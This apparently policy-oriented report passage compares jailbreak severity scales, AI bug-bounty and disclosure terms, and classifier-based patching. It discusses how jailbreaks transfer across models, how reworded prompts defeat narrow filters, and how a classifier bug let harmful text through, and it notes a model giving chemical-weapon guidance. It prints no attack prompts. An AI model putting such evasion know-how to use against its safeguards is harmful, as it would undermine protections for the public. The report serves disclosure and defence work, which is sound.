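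The Forum gives the top score for scope to a jailbreak that works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A jailbreak scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. Anthropic also allows a 0 when a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret. That makes sense for a jailbreak that took months to find, but someone else might soon rediscover an easy one.

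A 0 for capability gain does not mean that a jailbreak is harmless, and the Forum wants developers to handle such cases under their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. For example, attackers can already pay someone on the black market to flood a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do this gives them no new capability unless the model does it better. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari's *Explained*, an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, mentions a counterpart to Anthropic's rule that judgment may raise a level but not lower it.

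### Depth and transfer

CNAS had proposed its own four axes in June, before either scale appeared. Universality is the three-step measure of how many prompts and domains a jailbreak covers. Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

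| Question | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many tasks does it work? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Does it last through a long task? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does using it take? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
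| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| How do the scores combine? | Sum, then a level from 0 to 4 | Sum, then low to critical | No formula |

Depth should have its own axis, because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may fail long before the end of a real attack. Depth can also change quickly. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Under Anthropic's draft, such an extension could raise the scores for capability gain and breadth, but the new total alone would not show why it had risen.

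None of the three schemes has an axis for transfer between developers' models. One that does is the scoring formula of 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla started. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of 10 from the share of vendors affected ($V$), the share of models affected ($M$), the share of subjects to which a user can adapt the technique ($T$), and the average fidelity of the answers ($F$):

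$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30T + 0.30F)$$

0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80%, for a score of 6.95. The formula gives vendors more weight than models because a technique that gets past several companies' safeguards exposes a more general weakness. But it has no term for uplift, so a jailbreak that produced only textbook material from every model could score 10. The score is therefore more useful to a developer group for deciding whom to notify than for estimating harm.

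### Adding the scores

The scores on Anthropic's and the Forum's axes are ordinal. They rank jailbreaks, but a step from 1 to 2 need not represent the same increase in danger as a step from 3 to 4, so adding the scores can be misleading.

There is one set of assumptions under which addition works. Suppose that the danger of a jailbreak is the product of four factors, one for each axis, and that every extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same number $k$. With $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ for the four scores and $c$ for a constant,

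$$\text{danger} = c \cdot k^{\,g+b+w+d}$$

The sum then ranks jailbreaks correctly, and each extra point in the total multiplies the danger by the same factor. This fits Anthropic's intention that each level should be several times worse than the last. The draft needs a separate rule for zero gain because a score of 0 multiplies the danger by 1, not by 0. Without the rule, a useless jailbreak that was broad, easy and public would get a high total.

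The weakness of this grading is that it assumes a point is worth the same on every axis. For example, a hypothetical jailbreak P gives an expert-level attack on one vulnerability but hardly anyone could find it, while jailbreak Q gives a small advantage on a few tasks and many people could obtain it.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
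| P | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

P and Q start at the same level, wherever the cut-offs are. If expert-level help should be worth 6 points instead of 4, P is worse by two points. The scores on that axis are ordinal, and changing the 4 to a 6 would keep them in the same order, so the order can't determine which number is right. P also calls for a warning to the makers of the vulnerable software, while Q calls for a quick change to the classifiers before more people use the jailbreak.

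Anthropic's rule on judgment lets a grader raise P's rating, but not lower Q's if the sum overstates its danger. This bias is reasonable for a safety scale, as long as overrating many minor jailbreaks doesn't take staff away from serious ones. Publishing all four scores beside the level would take no extra work and would show how P and Q differ. CNAS keeps its axes separate instead of adding the scores, though officials would then have to decide how to weigh a narrow, deep jailbreak against a broad, shallow one.

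### A baseline that moves

Because both scales measure gain against other available tools, a jailbreak's severity score falls as those tools improve. The Forum openly accepts that a 0 in 2028 will not mean the same as a 0 in 2026. A good argument for this design is that if an attacker can get the same help from a free model, blocking it on one product achieves little and mostly inconveniences people who would have used it for defence. Defenders also benefit from better tools, as they did when scanners began to detect Log4Shell.

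If a scale grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to the help other models already offer, the grade can fall as more models offer that help, even though the help is still harmful. Every individual jailbreak could then get a lower grade while the total harm that attackers can do goes up. Such a scale can show a developer what its own product adds, but a government that wants to know how dangerous the whole field has become also needs an absolute measure.

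The baseline can move within months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two Astra models were solving a much harder exercise in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at that exercise. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

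A jailbreak's severity grade depends heavily on whether the grader considers what rival models can do with their safeguards or without them. FAR.AI, which subtitled its announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", had found cheap universal cyber jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 in its tests. If the grader counts anything an attacker can get from Grok with one of these jailbreaks as already available, a jailbreak of a better-guarded model provides no capability gain unless it exceeds what Grok can do. The weakest safeguards at any one developer would then lower the severity grades of jailbreaks of other developers' models.

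Another problem is that graders can underrate transferable jailbreaks. If one jailbreak works on five equally capable models, each developer could give it a 0 because the attacker can get the same help from the other four. A grader can avoid this by excluding from the baseline any model that the same jailbreak also defeats.

Before the Frontier Model Forum wrote the framework, its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from common practices. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level doesn't settle which baseline to use. The rule limits a grader's judgment after scoring, but a new assessment with a new baseline can still give a lower result.

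### Would two graders agree?

Graders have to make several judgments on which reasonable people could disagree. For capability gain, they need to know what every other tool can do and whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. For breadth, they have to decide when two tasks are distinct and whether a reworded prompt is still the same technique. For discoverability, they have to guess whether other people will find the jailbreak.

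If two graders agreed on each axis 80% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would match on all four only about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). They would agree on the final level more often, because each level covers a range of totals. Disagreement over whether the capability gain is 0 or 1 matters most, because a 0 ends the scoring and a 1 lets the other three axes count in full.

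Kumari reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. A useful trial would give the same transcripts to graders from a rival developer, a government institute and an independent laboratory, without showing them one another's scores. The trial should include jailbreaks whose gain is close to zero, since almost everyone will agree about the extremes.

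### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has given software flaws scores from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CVSS with giving vendors, security teams and regulators a common language, but argues that they misused it. US federal agencies and much of the private sector set repair deadlines by the basic severity score, which leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research finding that fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than picking them at random.

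Other systems have filled some of the gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A US government directive has replaced deadlines based on CVSS with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which uses a decision tree to choose an action. Resilient Cyber recommends combining such methods because each leaves out something important.

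The jailbreak scales improve on a bare severity score because two of their four axes concern how easily attackers could find and use the technique. They don't include evidence of actual misuse, but the developer of a hosted model could add it by searching past conversations for the technique. A software company usually can't do a similar search on its customers' computers. A jailbreak that appears in hundreds of suspicious accounts should get attention before one with the same score that nobody has used.

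The scales also ignore where a company has deployed the model. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot may produce an embarrassing answer, while the same jailbreak of an agent that controls live systems could shut them down. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access rather than by the technique. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this extra assessment, as they did with CVSS. The comparison is less discouraging for developers, because CVSS users had to choose among thousands of patches to install on their own systems, whereas the developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak once for all its customers.

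### Developers as graders

A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own product has a reason to grade it low, because a high grade could lead to an expensive repair, bad publicity or government action. The rule against lowering a level offers some protection against this, but a developer can avoid the rule by scoring capability gain as zero. That score depends on the baseline, which is the part of the scale most open to argument.

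*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI's head, Gleave, and his co-authors, reports that developers listen to outside researchers' findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these developers before release, so less well-connected researchers probably have a harder time.

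The same objection applies to who writes the scales. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses Anthropic of trying to set rules for the whole industry, although it agrees with the company that the jailbreak behind the dispute was minor. Moving the work to the Forum spreads control among six companies, but all six have models or products at stake. As of June 2026, the Forum also did not include SpaceXAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, some of whose models are among the easiest to jailbreak.

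Anthropic has answered part of the objection by calling its scale an early draft and asking academics, civil society and governments to criticize it. An outside grader would still need the developer's records. The difficulty is letting developers supply that evidence without letting them decide the result.

CNAS proposes that the US government decide how severe a jailbreak is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try them on other companies' models and assess the severity. Depending on the severity, the response could range from an ordinary patch to identity checks or withdrawing the model from public use. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, and testing across companies would show whether a jailbreak transfers to other models.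 But officials have interests too, especially if their government has already restricted a model because of a jailbreak and would be embarrassed if it turned out to be trivial.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber prefers an independent standards group, and suggests the AI Vulnerability Scoring System project at the security organisation OWASP. The project, which is still developing the system, includes companies and government agencies and covers other AI flaws as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member, so this recommendation isn't impartial either.

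### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Neither Anthropic's scale nor the Frontier Model Forum's applies to CBRN weapons. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed biosafety thresholds and a taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse, but no severity scale for jailbreaks. Bug bounties in this area use lists of questions, which measure breadth but give little information about uplift.

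Extending the cyber scales to weapons would require changes to the scoring as well as new examples. A grader can test an exploit by running it on a test computer but can't safely test instructions for a weapon, so the score for capability gain would depend on expert opinion and harmless substitute tasks. Giving a narrow jailbreak zero for breadth would also be less appropriate for weapons. A jailbreak that works on one software vulnerability may lose its value when the software's maker issues a patch, but one that gives a complete and correct route to a biological weapon could be catastrophic even if it works on nothing else.

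A moving baseline, which lowers a jailbreak's rating as the capabilities it unlocks become available elsewhere, is also harder to defend for biology. Log4Shell became less dangerous partly because defenders could find and repair it with the same tools that attackers had. Nobody can protect people from a pathogen that quickly, and information about how to make one stays dangerous even once it is easy to find. CNAS's axes would be easier to apply to biology because they don't refer to cyber tasks, but its measure of what a jailbreak unlocks also gives a low rating to capabilities that are already available.

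## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and on what terms

An outsider who finds a serious jailbreak needs to report it to the people who can fix it without revealing it to attackers. The standard procedure for this in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. Few AI developers accept jailbreak reports on those terms. Depending on the company and the subject, someone who reports the same technique might be paid $50,000 and required to keep it secret, or might receive only an automated reply.

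### The two biological bounties

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A later round, for classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a top reward of $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 2026, put the top reward at $35,000. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5 in 2025 and doubled the reward to $50,000 in July 2026.

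Both programmes now cover only biology, though people often call them CBRN bounties. OpenAI included chemical questions in the GPT-5 edition and has since dropped them. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon but fails on the biological questions would earn nothing under either programme's stated scope.

Both companies choose participants by application. OpenAI asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience. It used to accept applications only for short periods, such as three weeks in 2025, but its programme now runs all year, as Anthropic's does. From 27 July 2026 the programme covered only GPT-5.6, though OpenAI may have widened it since. OpenAI said it would tell participants about changes in scope, so an outsider may not know whether the programme covers a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra.

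Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers running. It also gives them the test questions, but not the rubric it uses to grade the answers for detail and accuracy. The company pays on a sliding scale and has sole discretion over what counts.

Participants in both programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic allows its participants to reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to reveal anything else, including jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, with no time limit. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 edition of its programme covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

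The rewards look less generous when averaged over all participants' hours. In the last campaign Anthropic described in January 2026, participants worked an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Even if that finding had earned the full $35,000, the average would have been about $20 an hour, not counting any smaller awards for partial jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), OpenAI's separate bounty for conventional security flaws pays up to $30,000 for most critical flaws in its main products and can pay $100,000, before bonuses, for an exceptional one.

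### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive reports of flaws. It also promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and said it would notify the US government of significant jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave described Anthropic's terms for jailbreak reports in an August 2026 essay. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

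| | OpenAI's biological bounty | Anthropic's biological bounty | Anthropic's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms as of | July 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| What counts | Universal jailbreaks that beat a fixed set of biosafety questions | Universal jailbreaks that draw detailed answers to a set of biological questions | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, including narrow ones |
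| Reward | $50,000, less for partial success | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Publication | NDA | Only with consent, even after a fix | After agreeing the timing |
| Telling other developers | No stated exception to the NDA | Only with consent | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure. The US government had restricted Fable 5 over a reported cyber jailbreak, and the company needed to show that it could handle such reports. The timing fits, but another possible reason is that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous for longer than most exploits. This is a good reason to keep biological prompts and answers secret, but a weaker one for stopping a researcher from saying that a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it.

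Someone who finds a jailbreak that fits none of these programmes can still email Anthropic. In the May 2026 rules for its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks but gives an address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that no safe method exists outside the bounties. But the rules are unclear about whether an emailed jailbreak gets the same protections as a security flaw, which include an acknowledgement within three business days and a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

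### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. These programmes cover conventional security problems, such as a way to steal company data or get into another user's account. Anthropic's security bounty also excludes jailbreaks, so the more important difference between companies is whether they offer another way to report them.

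Google says jailbreaks are a poor match for a disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that fixes need not take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The evidence on how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed is mixed. Anthropic took under three weeks to train a classifier against the jailbreak that Amazon had reported in Fable 5, although the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often. Barton-Cooper's template, which used only publicly known techniques, still worked on about a third of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Blocking one technique can be quick even if making a model generally robust takes years. Google's reason concerns how long repairs take, but a company that expects a slow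 repair has even more use for an early report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form is for content that is illegal in the user's country, and Google states there that a submission does not guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to explain the technique, so Google would receive one bad answer and have to work out that the same method produces hundreds of others.

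SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. This can be enough if someone qualified reads the messages and replies, but nobody replied to Barton-Cooper.

Published safety grades do not reflect these differences well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, considered disclosure and bug bounties in its summer 2026 index. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave report, it gave Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with jailbreak bounties. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

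### What happened to Barton-Cooper's reports

Barton-Cooper found his jailbreak in September 2025 and began reporting it that month. He used official channels where he could find them and personal contacts otherwise. Such contacts can get a report to the right team, but most researchers don't have them.

He has described only SpaceXAI's response in detail. In October 2025 he sent the company screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He says he has given the template to the affected developers he managed to contact and will share it with any others that get in touch.

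By the time Barton-Cooper published his results a year later, newer models from Anthropic and Meta resisted the template, and Grok 4 mostly did too. He thinks SpaceXAI may have acted against this particular jailbreak, but says nobody has confirmed it.

A model can become resistant to a jailbreak for reasons unrelated to any particular report. The developer may have improved its general safety training, put new classifiers around the model or learned of the technique elsewhere. Pliny the Liberator independently published a jailbreak that used similar techniques, and training a model to resist it could have blocked Barton-Cooper's as well. Barton-Cooper also noticed that a flag for biological risk often appeared in Grok's visible reasoning just before it refused a biology request. This suggests a new safeguard covering biology as a whole, which SpaceXAI might have added without reading his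 email.

To separate the effect of a report from general improvement, a tester could compare the reported jailbreak with a similar one that nobody had reported. If $r$ is the success rate of the reported jailbreak and $u$ that of the unreported one,

$$\text{effect of the report} \approx (r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}) - (u_{\text{before}} - u_{\text{after}})$$

If the reported jailbreak's success rate falls from 95% to 5% and the unreported one's falls from 90% to 60%, general improvement would explain about 30 of the 90 points, and the report could explain the other 60. That 60-point estimate would be too low if the fix also worked against the unreported jailbreak. The tester would also need results from the old version of the model, and with a closed model it may be too late to collect them. The developer could settle the question much more easily by telling the finder what it changed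 and when.

### One jailbreak, several developers

A transferable jailbreak may need to be reported to five or ten developers, whereas a flaw in one company's software usually has one obvious recipient. The developers will not all fix the jailbreak at the same time, so the first fix can put the other developers' users at risk.

Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build a software exploit from a public report of a vulnerability, or by studying the patch. A fix to a hosted model reveals less, because it stays on the developer's servers. But anyone who already has the jailbreak will notice that it has stopped working on one product and can try it on others. If the developer also publishes an account of the fix, attackers who did not have the jailbreak learn what to look for. With open-weight models, attackers can compare the old and new versions directly.

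A jailbreak that affects several companies is usually handled under an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet while those companies work on it. Embargoes become harder to manage as the number of companies grows. If five developers each have an 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 45 days, and their chances are independent, the chance that all five finish in time is only about one in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Telling more companies also increases the number of people who could leak the technique.

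An embargo on publishing a jailbreak needs an end date, because a fix may never reach every copy of an open-weight model. DeepSeek, for example, can release a safer version of a model, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. A finder who promised to wait until every affected model was safe might never be able to publish. The finder also has to decide what would still be too dangerous to publish after the embargo ends.

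Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that NDAs make it legally ambiguous whether a bounty participant can report the same jailbreak to another affected company. Read literally, the terms of Anthropic's biological bounty programme forbid this without consent, because they cover disclosure of any jailbreak outside the programme. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic says that researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations and that it will never try to restrict this. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also encourages researchers to work with other AI organisations.

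Someone who finds a jailbreak could get around the problem by telling the other developers first and applying to a bounty afterwards. They might lose the reward, since Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that are new to it and another participant could report the same one in the meantime. Anthropic could also warn its competitors, because its terms let it share what participants submit. But the terms don't require it to, and the finder might never learn whether it had.

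### Secrecy or publication after an embargo

The main argument for secrecy is that anyone who reads a working universal jailbreak can copy and use it, whereas an attacker who reads about a software flaw often still has to write an exploit. There are also people who would use a published jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

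Secrecy can also be justified after a fix. Some of the prompts that OpenAI had blocked in 2023 worked again after light rewording, so a detailed account of a fixed jailbreak may show attackers where to start. Details of the classifiers would also help them. Even a list of success rates carries some risk, because attackers can use it to find the models that are easiest to break. Barton-Cooper recognised this risk but published his list because he thought defenders and the public needed the information.

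One argument for publishing a jailbreak after an embargo is that if it stays secret, the developer can put off the repair or call the problem minor with little harm to its reputation. Permanent secrecy also keeps customers from comparing products, governments from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take, and other researchers from checking whether a fix works on variants of the jailbreak.

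Permanent secrecy may also drive away the people the bounties are meant to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults. They also point to comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, which were mostly critical of its NDA. These comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away, but a dissatisfied finder has worrying alternatives. Some finders already post their jailbreaks on social media. According to the same essay, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

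When Anthropic reports flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to publish details 30 days after reporting a serious vulnerability and 45 days after reporting any other, or once a patch is out, unless there is a compelling security reason to do otherwise. These periods would not suit every jailbreak, because a software patch can remove a flaw completely, while a new classifier may only make a jailbreak less reliable. Still, the policy shows that a company can use a temporary embargo with an exception for dangerous cases instead of requiring permanent silence.

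Much of the conflict over disclosure disappears if the prompt and the finding are treated separately. Attackers benefit most from the exact prompt and the harmful answers. Customers and governments mainly need to know which models failed, on which subjects, how reliably, and whether the developer has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This seems a better default than keeping everything secret or publishing everything. A few biological jailbreaks might need longer secrecy, for example if even a general description would let a skilled attacker reconstruct the method.

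### Does liability discourage replies?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. If a company acknowledges a jailbreak and someone later uses it to cause harm, the victims could cite the correspondence as proof that the company knew of the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

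Their evidence that developers worry about liability is reasonable. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm linked to the most advanced AI models, then retreated after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. But this evidence concerns what the two companies wanted from lawmakers. Neither company refuses reports. Both pay for jailbreaks, which creates the kind of record they should avoid if the argument is right.

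Another weakness of the argument is that an ignored report still leaves a record. Barton-Cooper has a copy of what he sent to SpaceXAI and the automated reply. A court might judge a company more harshly if it received a detailed warning and did nothing than if it investigated, so a cautious lawyer could just as well advise the company to answer every report. SpaceXAI's silence could equally be the result of too few staff or a badly monitored inbox. Internal documents might show the real reason, as might a comparison of how companies respond to similar reports before and after a change in liability law. Without such evidence, the effect of liability on replies is a plausible guess.

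### Proposed remedies

Testers face legal risks. Asking a model for harmful material normally breaks its developer's usage policy, even if the tester only wants to report the result. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Companies commonly make this promise for security research, but if their security programmes exclude jailbreaks, the promise may not cover people who look for them.

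In January 2026 HackerOne extended its safe-harbour protections to AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This gives companies common wording to adopt, but HackerOne can't waive another company's right to sue. Under its security rules, Anthropic decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it withdraws protection from anyone who makes threats or demands payment for a report. The second condition is sensible, but the first leaves the tester dependent on the company's judgment. A promise not to sue also doesn't stop an automated system from suspending the tester's account, which has already happened to researchers who sent harmful requests for an audit of judges. A useful safe harbour for jailbreak research would protect accounts as well, perhaps by registering testers in advance.

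Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to narrow their NDAs, publish their grading rubrics, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year on every kind of serious harm. None of these changes needs a new institution. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept reports on biology all year, but neither has an open programme covering every kind of serious harm.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would take a single report of a jailbreak and deal with every affected company. It would check the finder's identity, grade the jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all the developers and relevant government bodies together under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers, and report how long each company took to fix the jailbreak. Developers would still make their own fixes,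 but they could no longer keep a finding quiet indefinitely.

The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has accepted reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes among affected companies and published advisories once they were ready. In July 2026, researchers at six American universities released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome FLARE-AI as a first step but say it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

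A clearing house for jailbreaks would have some problems that software coordinators mostly avoid. It would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it a valuable target for thieves. It would need biologists and weapons experts to judge answers that it could not safely test. If developers paid for it, they might gain influence over its grades. Under CNAS's alternative, US government agencies would receive the reports. This would avoid dependence on the companies' money, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and finders outside the United States might be reluctant to cooperate with an American security agency.

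Developers can also share what they learn with each other, without an outside body, under an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum arranged among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it regularly and to publish how much they use it. The agreement could undo some of the damage done by restrictive NDAs, because a company that received a jailbreak through its bounty could warn the other members. But someone who finds a jailbreak can't report it through the agreement, and the agreement doesn't help developers outside the Forum, which as of June 2026 included SpaceXAI and DeepSeek.

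## How developers patch a jailbreak, and what the patch costs

Unlike most software flaws, a jailbreak rarely comes from faulty code that an engineer can correct. Developers usually patch one by training a model or a classifier on new examples, and they can't be sure in advance what else the training will change. A patch that is too narrow fails as soon as someone rewords the prompt, while one that is too broad blocks people who meant no harm.

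### From report to release

Staff who confirm a report also need to find out which safeguard failed. During tests of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced it to a bug in the surrounding software that retraining the classifier would not have fixed. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but the system could send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the flag.

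In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the later steps in detail and give times for them. Their automated system updates a safeguard classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. When a new jailbreak technique gets past the classifier, Sangfor's staff confirm it, describe it and collect at least 30 examples.

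A language model then turns the examples into rewriting rules that capture the form of the technique. The system applies these rules to ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, across ten categories of harm. This produces about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless ones closely resemble harmful requests, so that the classifier learns to judge requests by their content and not just their form.

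After automated checks for mislabelled examples, the deployed classifier judges each remaining example eight times. The system keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. It then trains a fresh classifier on these examples and on everything it kept from earlier rounds. This helps the new classifier recognise old threats, and Sangfor can discard a bad round without affecting the next.

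The decision to release depends on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The new version of the classifier can go live if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. In the remaining cases, the system trains the classifier further. After two failures, a person takes over.

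The 5-point limit applies only to the change from one version to the next, so small losses could add up over many rounds. This didn't happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe. The score on the first technique they patched was 96.7 after that patch and 96.2 five rounds later.

A round takes about 16 hours: two of staff work, five to generate examples, three to check them and six to train. Extra training adds about eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for each threat. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on the other, an attack in a language with little training data.

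These times start when staff begin working on a threat, so they don't include how long attackers had been using it. Sangfor's classifier is also small and handles only single exchanges. Anthropic took nearly three weeks to patch the jailbreak that Amazon reported in Fable 5, though it was working with the government and other companies at the same time. The two figures are for different jobs, and neither is a good estimate of how long a typical jailbreak keeps working.

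### One prompt or a whole technique

The quickest patch is a filter that recognises the wording of the reported prompt, but an attacker can get around it by rewording the prompt. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole technique after seeing one example of it.

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak techniques against three models, each with an input classifier in front. For each technique, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of one example, aimed at different harmful requests. They then compared several ways of using the variants to repair the defenses, including having a language model write text-matching rules and retraining the input classifier. They tested each repair on new requests that used the same technique and on altered versions of the technique, such as one that used a different code.

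Retraining the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original techniques and by 93.6% on the altered ones. The text-matching rules cut it more than 15-fold on the original techniques, but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the classifier did. Across both tests, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks when trained on only the original examples, and about 1.3% when trained with the full set of variants.

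A team can use the same comparison to test its patch. If the success rate drops to zero on the reported prompt but stays high on altered versions, the patch blocks only that prompt. If the rate also drops on versions that the team did not use in training, the patch covers at least part of the technique. Other people should write the test versions where possible, because a team's own variants tend to resemble one another. Sangfor tested its final classifier on published attacks that it had not trained on. The F1 scores for the three techniques were between 92 and 97, compared with 71 to 82 before the patches.

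The team also has to test harmless requests written in the same form. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones in that test. After retraining, it caught about 98% of the harmful requests and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

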